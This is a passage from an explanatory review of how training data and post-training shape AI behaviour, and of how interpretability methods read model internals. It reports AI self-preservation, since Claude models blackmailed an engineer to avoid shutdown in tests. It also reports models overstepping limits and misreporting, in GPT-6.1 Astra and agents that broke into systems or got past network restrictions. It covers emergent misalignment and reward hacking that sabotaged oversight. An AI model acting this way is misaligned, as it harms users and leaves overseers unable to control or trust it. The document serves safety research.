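Companies have also tried filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic pretrained models without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33 per cent relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities. OpenAI stated in the documentation for an open model that it had filtered pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of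 the Deep Ignorance researchers, told the magazine that the companies could certainly do this kind of work but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do.

Better classifiers may not overcome another limit of filtering. Anthropic warns that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. For example, a model that learns how vaccines work also learns a fair amount about viruses.

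### What a frontier developer reports

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, played an office assistant about to be shut down. In some versions, the model could save itself by blackmailing an engineer with emails that revealed an affair. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 per cent of trials.

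Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered two explanations for this behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have come from pretraining, with post-training failing to cover this kind of situation. They concluded that the second explanation was largely correct. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model works on its own with email and other tools. They argue that when the model faces an unfamiliar situation, it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI on the web usually go. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if post-training had attached good behaviour mainly to the Claude character.

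Anthropic's remedy resembles that of Tice and colleagues, but Anthropic applied it after pretraining, by training finished base models on synthetic documents before teaching them to chat. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of how it wants the model to behave. Others were fictional stories about AIs that behave well and explain why, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

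The researchers also rewrote the same documents as questions and answers and trained separate models on those. The models trained on the documents learned the constitution better. Their explanation is that the model got used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, while chat data mainly teaches it how to use what it already knows.

This is the best evidence that the method works on commercial models, but it comes from Anthropic, which sells them. The tests cover a few staged scenarios, and most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but Anthropic changed several things at once and trained Haiku 4.5 directly on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents work better than chat. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining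 generalize?* takes up the same question, starting from the findings of Tice and colleagues.

Documents can also instil a value that developers' usual training barely addresses. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 3,000 synthetic documents, many of them reports claiming that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other species. The documents contained no instructions to care about animals. The trained model scored 77 per cent on 26 animal welfare questions graded by another model, while a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with a similar message scored 40 per cent. In a separate comparison, documents that tied compassion to being an AI worked better than those that praised compassion in general.

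The comparison between documents and question-and-answer pairs is confounded, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The difference also nearly disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, when the two models scored 52.2 and 51.7 per cent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that this conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding. They suspect the order of training explains the conflict, because they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a disposition taught through documents will last.

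### Which changes worked as planned

Developers can specify in advance some of the properties that scale and data fix in a model, so the argument's second premise, that nobody can do this, is too broad. Tice and colleagues chose an average tendency beforehand and commissioned documents to produce it. Anthropic did much the same with larger models. Both got a large change in the intended direction without knowing anything about the individual weights.

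Researchers were much less able to predict which documents would work. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. The fiction had much less effect than the documents about specific dilemmas, even though Anthropic's stories helped considerably. The size of the models, the narrated reasons in Anthropic's stories or the tests might explain why the results differed, but no experiment has separated these factors. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter with documents full of false biology because they expected false beliefs to be harder to correct than ignorance. The documents often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject, possibly by making the models more familiar with its vocabulary.

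The choice of model to write the training documents also mattered. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same templates to three language models and trained on the documents each one wrote. Training on documents from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 47 per cent, compared with 37 and 38 per cent for the other two. They ran each version only once, so part of the gap may be chance, but nobody could have told from the templates alone which model to choose.

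The premise therefore still holds for side effects and for tendencies that nobody thought to write documents about. Developers can commission text to counter a problem only after they have imagined or observed it. Anthropic discovered the blackmail problem in an assessment during Claude 4's training, after the model had been pretrained on the web's stories about AI.

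## What post-training changes and what it leaves

Developers who find a fault in a pretrained model, as Anthropic did with blackmail, usually try to correct it with more training. If the model then passes tests, the fault may be gone or only hidden. Similarly, a model that starts solving equations after post-training may have already learned how in pretraining.

### Adding, eliciting, suppressing and removing

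An assistant may translate English into Welsh on request while its base model responds to the same request with a list of similar requests. To test whether post-training added the skill or only elicited it, a developer can give the base model a page of English sentences, each followed by its Welsh translation, and end the page with a new English sentence. If the base model continues with a good translation, post-training only elicited the skill. If it fails however the developer prompts it, post-training probably added the skill.

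In the opposite case, an assistant no longer explains how to pick a lock. Post-training may have suppressed the knowledge or removed it, and retraining the model can help researchers tell which.

| Change | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Prompt the base model with worked examples and sample many answers | It keeps failing, and the trained model's score depends on how much relevant material the training contained |
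| Eliciting | Use the same prompts, or train briefly on examples that teach the format but not the content | The base model succeeds |
| Suppressing | Reword the request, then retrain briefly and compare with a model that never had the ability | The ability returns sooner than the comparison model learns it |
| Removing | Use the same rewording and retraining | The ability returns no sooner than the comparison model learns it |

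A developer can put a number on the last two tests. If the treated model needs $n$ examples to reach a given score and the comparison model needs $n_0$, the saving is:

$$1 - \frac{n}{n_0}$$

If a model relearns lock-picking from 50 examples and the comparison model needs 1,000, the saving is 95 per cent, so most of the knowledge was still there. A saving near zero suggests removal. The right sort of comparison is a model whose pretraining text left the subject out, like the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. At frontier scale, making one would require another pretraining run. A developer also can never be sure that an ability is absent, since a better prompt might still bring it out.

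Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar test on dispositions, using models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model towards a behaviour, such as giving safe answers, then trained it the opposite way until its score was back near the starting point. They then repeated the original training. Models that had received more of it the first time relearned the behaviour faster despite having matched scores beforehand, so the earlier training had left effects that the scores did not measure.

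### The argument that the largest dataset wins

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect post-training to be shallow. A model that predicts text can also compress it. A token with a predicted probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of one in 1,000 takes about ten, so reducing the loss is the same as shortening the stored text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so when it has to compress several datasets together, it saves the most space by favouring the largest, where each improvement applies to more tokens.

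Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller post-training data and $D_3$ a still smaller dataset that arrives later. The theorem compares the model's compression of $D_1$ and $D_2$, written $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, as $D_3$ grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor", so the effect on the post-training data is about $k$ times the effect on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

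The proof is less solid than the intuition. It assumes that every dataset follows the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation. It also treats the model as compressing all the data at once, whereas real training uses the datasets in order. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because the paper defines $\gamma$ as a constant minus the compression rate, which would make higher values better, but treats a rise in $\gamma$ as a loss of quality.

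The experiments therefore matter more. In one, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on a dataset split into three parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. The later copies reached a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

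The other main experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were nearly back to their pretrained behaviour.

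They also found that this rebound grows with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost the effects of their training faster at first. A 72-billion-weight model also rebounded, but that test only confirms that the effect exists at this size. To vary the amount of pretraining, they tested copies of one small model, TinyLlama, saved after 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. Later copies rebounded more strongly, but they had also been through more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of longer training. They left a quantitative account of how the rebound depends on model size to future work.

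Other researchers have found that data, as well as size, influences reversal. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples cause much more reversal than others, especially those that conflict most with the aligned model's predictions. Huang and colleagues found that models aligned on narrow, repetitive data lost their safety faster than models aligned on varied data. A developer can use more varied alignment data without changing the amount of pretraining.

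### Why token counts cannot settle it

A pipeline with 550 billion pretraining tokens (the number Tice and colleagues used, including midtraining) and about 4 billion fine-tuning tokens has a ratio of nearly 140 to 1. If a small new dataset makes the model's predictions on its pretraining text worse by 0.001 bits per token, then by the theorem its predictions on the fine-tuning text should get worse by roughly 0.14 bits per token, multiplied by a constant that nobody has measured for a real model.

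This calculation assumes that all 550 billion tokens counteract the fine-tuning, but most of them have no bearing on whether an assistant should blackmail an engineer. If 1 per cent of the text affects how the model expects an AI to behave, the relevant ratio is 5.5 billion to 4 billion, or about 1.4 to 1.

The experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which late documents had a strong effect, suggests that order matters too. The learning rate also affects how far each token moves the weights, and many fine-tuning runs compute the loss only on the assistant's responses. Two pipelines with the same ratio could therefore produce models that keep very different amounts of their post-training.

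### A small dataset with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. At 300 tokens per example, the dataset would total 1.8 million tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the 4 billion above.

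*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of bad answers was 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the model must have been responding to the apparent intention behind it.

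In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect with incorrect advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. When they mixed good and bad examples, 25 per cent bad examples were enough to cause mild misalignment with the health data, but the coding data needed 75 per cent. The effect can also be large in bigger open models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

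The exact rates are somewhat doubtful because they depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold. Most studies use fewer than about fifty questions and another model as judge. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models with 3,202 questions on eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with almost the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. In Nadaf's own runs on a model with 14 billion weights, insecure code did not cause more misalignment than the educational version. The model gave bad answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. The broad effect is well established, but the role of intention may depend on the model.

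### How both findings can be true

Ji and colleagues found that models easily lose what a small dataset taught them, but Betley's team found that a small dataset can change a model's behaviour in almost every context. These results are consistent if fine-tuning mostly selects among tendencies the model already has.

Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many personas, or kinds of character, because web text has many kinds of author. They suggest that training on bad advice makes the reckless personas more active, so the model shows their other behaviour too. To look for these personas, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features. One feature that became more active after the bad training normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and increasing it made the original model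 misbehave. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of similar features and found stories about villains and domination.

A toy calculation shows why a few examples could be enough. Suppose a model acts as if its author were careful with probability 0.999 and reckless with probability 0.001. A reckless author writes insecure code half the time and a careful one 1 per cent of the time, so each insecure example multiplies the odds of recklessness by 50. After three examples:

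$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 50^3 \approx 125$$

The probability that the model is playing a reckless author would now be over 99 per cent. The change is just as easy to undo. A secure example is about twice as likely from a careful author as from a reckless one, so 14 of them would bring the probability back below 1 per cent. Gradient descent changes a model much more slowly than this, and nobody has shown that it follows the same rule. But Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more broad misalignment, as one would expect if the model treats each subject as further evidence about the author's character.

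The main rival explanation, from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, which would make emergent misalignment an example of Ji's rebound. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether misaligned models and their pretrained versions gave harmful answers to the same questions. On their two larger question sets, the average correlation was 0.30, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. Erosion also can't explain why Wang and colleagues got just as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

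Misaligned models are easy to repair, at least on the surface. Wang's team retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The repaired models went back to behaving like a post-trained assistant rather than a pretrained model.

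Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a flaw in one such repair. Their model seemed to recover after 40 good examples and then resist being misaligned again, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again. Huang and colleagues also found that a few steps of bad training could bring misalignment back after a repair, so by the relearning test the repair had only suppressed it.

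### Preferences and scale

Some researchers think that larger models also develop more settled preferences of their own. Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety make this claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether one set of scores could explain the choices. Their formula gives each outcome an average value $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

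$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ is worth one unit more than $y$ and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time. No set of scores can fit a model that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles were rarer, and the formula fitted better, in models that did better on MMLU.

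Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are sceptical of this kind of evidence. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed a great deal with the wording and format. A model can answer consistently when asked one way and still give different answers when asked another way. MMLU scores are also a poor measure of scale, because better data and post-training raise them too. A model that understands the questions better will also answer more consistently, whatever its preferences.

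Mazeika and colleagues' claim that preferences become more consistent as models become more capable is plausible, but it doesn't show that scale makes those preferences harder to change. They retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions.

### What more reinforcement learning changes

As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute, token counts become even less informative. If OLMo 3 Think wrote eight answers to each of its 105,000 prompts, at 10,000 tokens each, one pass would produce 8.4 billion tokens. The model would write all of that text itself, so the only outside information would be 840,000 rewards, one for each answer.

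Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of eight answers is right. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is less than one in 10,000, and the model learns nothing from a group with no right answers. Over a long run, however, training may go beyond elicitation. The model may learn to solve easy problems and then use those methods on harder ones, and by the end it may have abilities that no prompt could have brought out of the base model.

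Developers also have less control over the details, because they specify a reward instead of writing the answers. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four subjects. It became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy". They concluded that misalignment must be easy to specify, since a reward of a single number per answer was enough to produce it.

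A reward can also go wrong by accident. Models trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they scored zero on the team's main misalignment test, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI ran into a similar difficulty with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. The company had planned to release it in October 2026 but decided against it after internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September cited in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do, and it did not always report its own actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (quoted more fully in Rai (2026),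 *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

The fault came with progress on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished, which Digital Trends describes in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are there because the user has not given permission. Jain said it remains difficult to balance persistence with respect for those permissions. OpenAI still has to investigate the cause of the regression and has not said whether reinforcement learning was responsible.

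OpenAI could withhold the model without explaining the fault, because it had tests that exposed the fault and a previous version to compare the model with. Such testing is harder when the model inaccurately reports what it did, because testers then have to check its actions against another record.

Withholding a model from the public also does not control how it behaves inside the company. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 20 September, another agent got past network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. That agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI is still refining Astra's underlying model for possible use in later versions of GPT-6.

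## What interpretability methods can read in a large model

Testers might also check a model's account of its actions against its internal activity, which interpretability research tries to read.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The easiest step is to show that its activations contain this information, by training a probe on them to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. But later layers may not use that information. To show that the model does use it, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. A complete account would trace every step from prompt to answer, which would also let the researcher rule out other causes.

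Even a successful edit can mislead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that the model did not normally use. A two-number activation shows how this can happen. Let the first number be 1 for a test and −1 for an ordinary prompt, and suppose no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, but it is always 0 in normal use. The researcher picks the diagonal direction $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which does separate the two kinds of prompt, and replaces the test prompt's reading along $d$ with the ordinary prompt's:

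$$(1,0) + \big[(-1,0)\cdot d - (1,0)\cdot d\big]\,d = (1,0) - \sqrt{2}\,d = (0,-1)$$

The second number is now −1, so the behaviour changes and $d$ looks like the model's test detector, even though it does nothing in the unedited model. Researchers can also make the opposite error and miss a route that the model uses. If a model has two routes to the same answer, it may behave normally after a researcher cuts one of them, even though it was using that route.

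### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its designer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), like the one Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used to look for personas, starts without a list of concepts. Its encoder gives each entry in a large learned dictionary a strength $f_i$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector $x$ by adding up the corresponding directions $d_i$, each of length one:

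$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder ($e_i$ and $c_i$) and the decoder ($d_i$ and $b$) to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part penalises differences between the rebuilt vector and the original. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries, which keeps most entries at zero.

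In the earlier heat and metal example, the vector at "kettle" was (0.4, 2.2), or two units of heat plus one of metal. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an exact decomposition has no error and a penalty of $0.2 \times 3 = 0.60$. Slightly weaker strengths of 1.9 and 0.9 give an error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.56, for a lower total of 0.58. Minimising the loss therefore makes the strengths a little too small, a fault called shrinkage. According to Barez and colleagues, newer designs reduce shrinkage by choosing which features are active separately from measuring their strength, or by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and dropping the penalty.

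For a while, it was unclear whether SAEs would work on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception, security flaws in code and expressions of inner conflict.

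The team warned against reading too much into such labels. Any model trained on novels and news can be expected to represent lying, so a feature that responds to text about lying doesn't show that the model lies.

### How common a concept must be to get its own feature

The 2024 work also found that a dictionary was more likely to have a feature for a concept that occurs often in text. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Chemical elements mentioned often in the text nearly always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

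Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary has a feature for it, using elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of working features. In the largest dictionary, about 12 million of the 34 million features were working, meaning they became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

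Merullo and colleagues estimate that a trillion tokens of text would be enough for their larger OLMo model to form good linear encodings of relations whose pairs are this rare. More training text therefore makes a complete dictionary harder to build, because the model can learn more rare concepts.

Such a dictionary would be very large. For the smaller OLMo 3, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a billion features would need a billion encoder directions and a billion decoder directions. That is about 8 trillion weights, compared with 7 billion in the model itself. If each feature needed about 1,000 examples, training would take around a trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, that would require about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 200 times the compute of the model's own pretraining. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, and the rule overstates the compute because most features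 are inactive on any token. But the estimate covers only one of 32 layers. Templeton and colleagues reached the same conclusion for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size they did not publish. They thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model has, and that finding the rest with their method would take much more compute than training the model had.

A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, it might represent New York City by combining features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State". It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on the dictionary's training data or the model's pretraining data, because the two are very similar.

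Since 2024, researchers have made dictionaries more efficient and have released ready-made ones for open models such as Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Others sample specialised text to capture rare concepts. But a rare feature can be unreliable even after a dictionary includes it. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features active on a sentence stayed active on a paraphrase of it, using dictionaries that keep only the $k$ strongest features on each token.

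| Features kept per token ($k$) | Chance that a rare feature survives a paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5 per cent |
| 64 | 59.1 per cent |
| 128 | 49.7 per cent |

Reconstruction became more accurate over the same range. With a larger $k$, many features have nearly equal scores around the cut-off, so a small change in wording can push one of them below it. A modified training objective raised the survival rate by about 9 percentage points. The test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and its "rare" features were active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of tokens. A feature for a London borough would be active far less often, and the researchers excluded features that rare because there were too few examples to measure them.

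### What dictionaries get wrong

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. The missing part affects how well a model predicts text. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features in 2024, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

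A dictionary's features also change with its size. The 1-million-feature dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million-feature dictionary had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. This is called feature splitting, and it makes the number of concepts in a model hard to determine because the count depends on the dictionary.

Feature absorption is a bigger problem for anyone using a feature as an alarm. Suppose the dictionary for the kettle example has room for a third entry, "hot metal", pointing exactly along the vector at "kettle". That entry alone can rebuild the vector with a strength of about 2.1, for a total loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for heat and metal together. Training therefore favors the specific feature alone, and the heat feature stays inactive on a hot kettle. Similarly, a "deception" feature could be reliable on most texts but inactive on one kind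 of deception that has its own entry, and the usual test examples would not reveal the gap.

Dictionaries also depend on the random seed used in training. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only 30 per cent were shared. If a dictionary simply listed the model's features, two runs should produce nearly the same list.

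Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers trained SAEs on untrained language models with random weights. In several settings, the features got similar average interpretability scores to those from trained models. A readable feature may therefore reflect the structure of the text more than anything the model has learned. The survey recommends testing a feature's description on difficult negative cases, such as texts that share the vocabulary but lack the concept.

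### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has a similar design, but it takes the input to a feed-forward step and predicts the step's output, again using only a few active features. Each feature has an input direction, which determines when it becomes active, and an output direction, which it adds to the predicted output.

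Researchers can rarely check either method, because nobody knows a real model's true features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small model whose true features are known. It has five layers, was trained on children's stories, and allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward step to be active at once. The neurons' output vectors therefore serve as the true features for checking a method's results.

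| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, as a share of the variation | 3.8 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Average similarity to the true vectors (1 is perfect) | 0.465 | 0.709 |

A similarity of 0.465 corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees, and 0.709 to about 45. The SAE left out less than 4 per cent of the variation, but most of its directions were badly wrong, so low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the real units. The transcoder had an advantage in this test because the model's feed-forward step has exactly the form a transcoder assumes.

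To find out which features matter for a given answer, researchers estimate each one's attribution. If $g$ is the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over another, then:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \,(g \cdot d_i)$$

A feature with a strength of 2 and $g \cdot d_i = 0.3$ adds about 0.6 to the preferred answer's score. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The features that did the most to raise the score of "sad" relative to "happy" responded to a wish for solitude and to sadness. Some of the most active features merely responded to the words "be" and "alone". Across the case studies, attributions correlated at about 0.8 with the effect of switching the features off.

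An attribution graph extends this calculation to the whole model. Researchers replace the feed-forward steps with transcoder features and hold the attention pattern fixed for one prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, plus an error term for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. If a feature receives 5 units in total, the graph might show an arrow of 3 from one source, 1.5 from another and 0.5 from the error. Researchers delete the weak arrows to make the graph readable. For a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the graph could show whether the model reaches Sacramento through Los Angeles and California or recalls it directly.

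Korznikov and colleagues used the simpler method of removing neurons and found that small groups of neurons could explain predictions in their specially built model. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95 per cent of that probability, and removing them left 20 per cent of it, so they explained this one prediction almost completely. Fourteen of 15 other prompts also needed fewer than 50 neurons.

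Commercial models are much harder to interpret. Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and its researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph explains the model's response to only one prompt, so a graph for a harmless request is little help in predicting how the model would handle a harmful one.

### Reading activations as words

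Researchers can use the model's own list of tokens as a dictionary instead of building one. The oldest version of this method, the logit lens, takes the vector from a middle layer and scores it against every token as if it came from the last layer. It works poorly in early layers because the model encodes information differently from layer to layer.

In July 2026, a team at Anthropic published a correction for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a middle-layer vector $h_\ell$ would change the last-layer vectors at the same position and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

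$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ converts it into last-layer terms, and the model's usual scoring then gives a ranked list of words. Merullo and colleagues' maps for facts use the same kind of average, but each map covers one relation, whereas this lens covers anything the model might go on to output. The lens is also much smaller than the billion-feature dictionary. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, $J_\ell$ has about 17 million entries per layer, compared with 8 trillion for the dictionary.

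The lens can reveal steps that never appear in the output. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At a word in the middle of the copied sentence, the top readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successive layers. When the model read buggy code, the lens detected the bug before the model had written anything about it.

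To test whether the model uses these representations, the team asked it to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped the lens direction for that item with the direction for another. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 88 per cent of trials. The team then took a different kind of vector for each concept and split it into the part that lens directions could express and the remainder. Swapping the first part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials and swapping the remainder in 5 per cent, although the first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variation. This is good evidence that the model relies on a small part of its activity when it reports what it is thinking of. The team built the lens from effects on output, so some connection was inevitable, but that alone would not predict so large a gap.

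In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic compares this small part of a model's activity to the thoughts a person can describe and control. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind this comparison, discuss it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response, so their commentary is not a fully independent check. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, argues that the result does not show whether Claude has experiences.

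The lens's limits matter more to developers. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the team is working on extensions. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it captures at most 10 per cent of the variation in activity in any layer. A model can also use a property that the lens misses. When the team asked the model to continue a passage that needed an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the readings only when the team asked for the part of speech.

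Another method trains a copy of the model to answer questions about the original's activations in ordinary sentences. Barez and colleagues report that such explainers usually work better when they start as copies of the model they explain, which suggests that a model already encodes much of what is needed to interpret itself. Models can also sometimes name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. But in one study, these tools did not help investigators predict a model's behaviour any better than reading its transcripts did. Another study found that an explainer could pass the standard tests without seeing the activations, so a plausible explanation may be a guess from the prompt.

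### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

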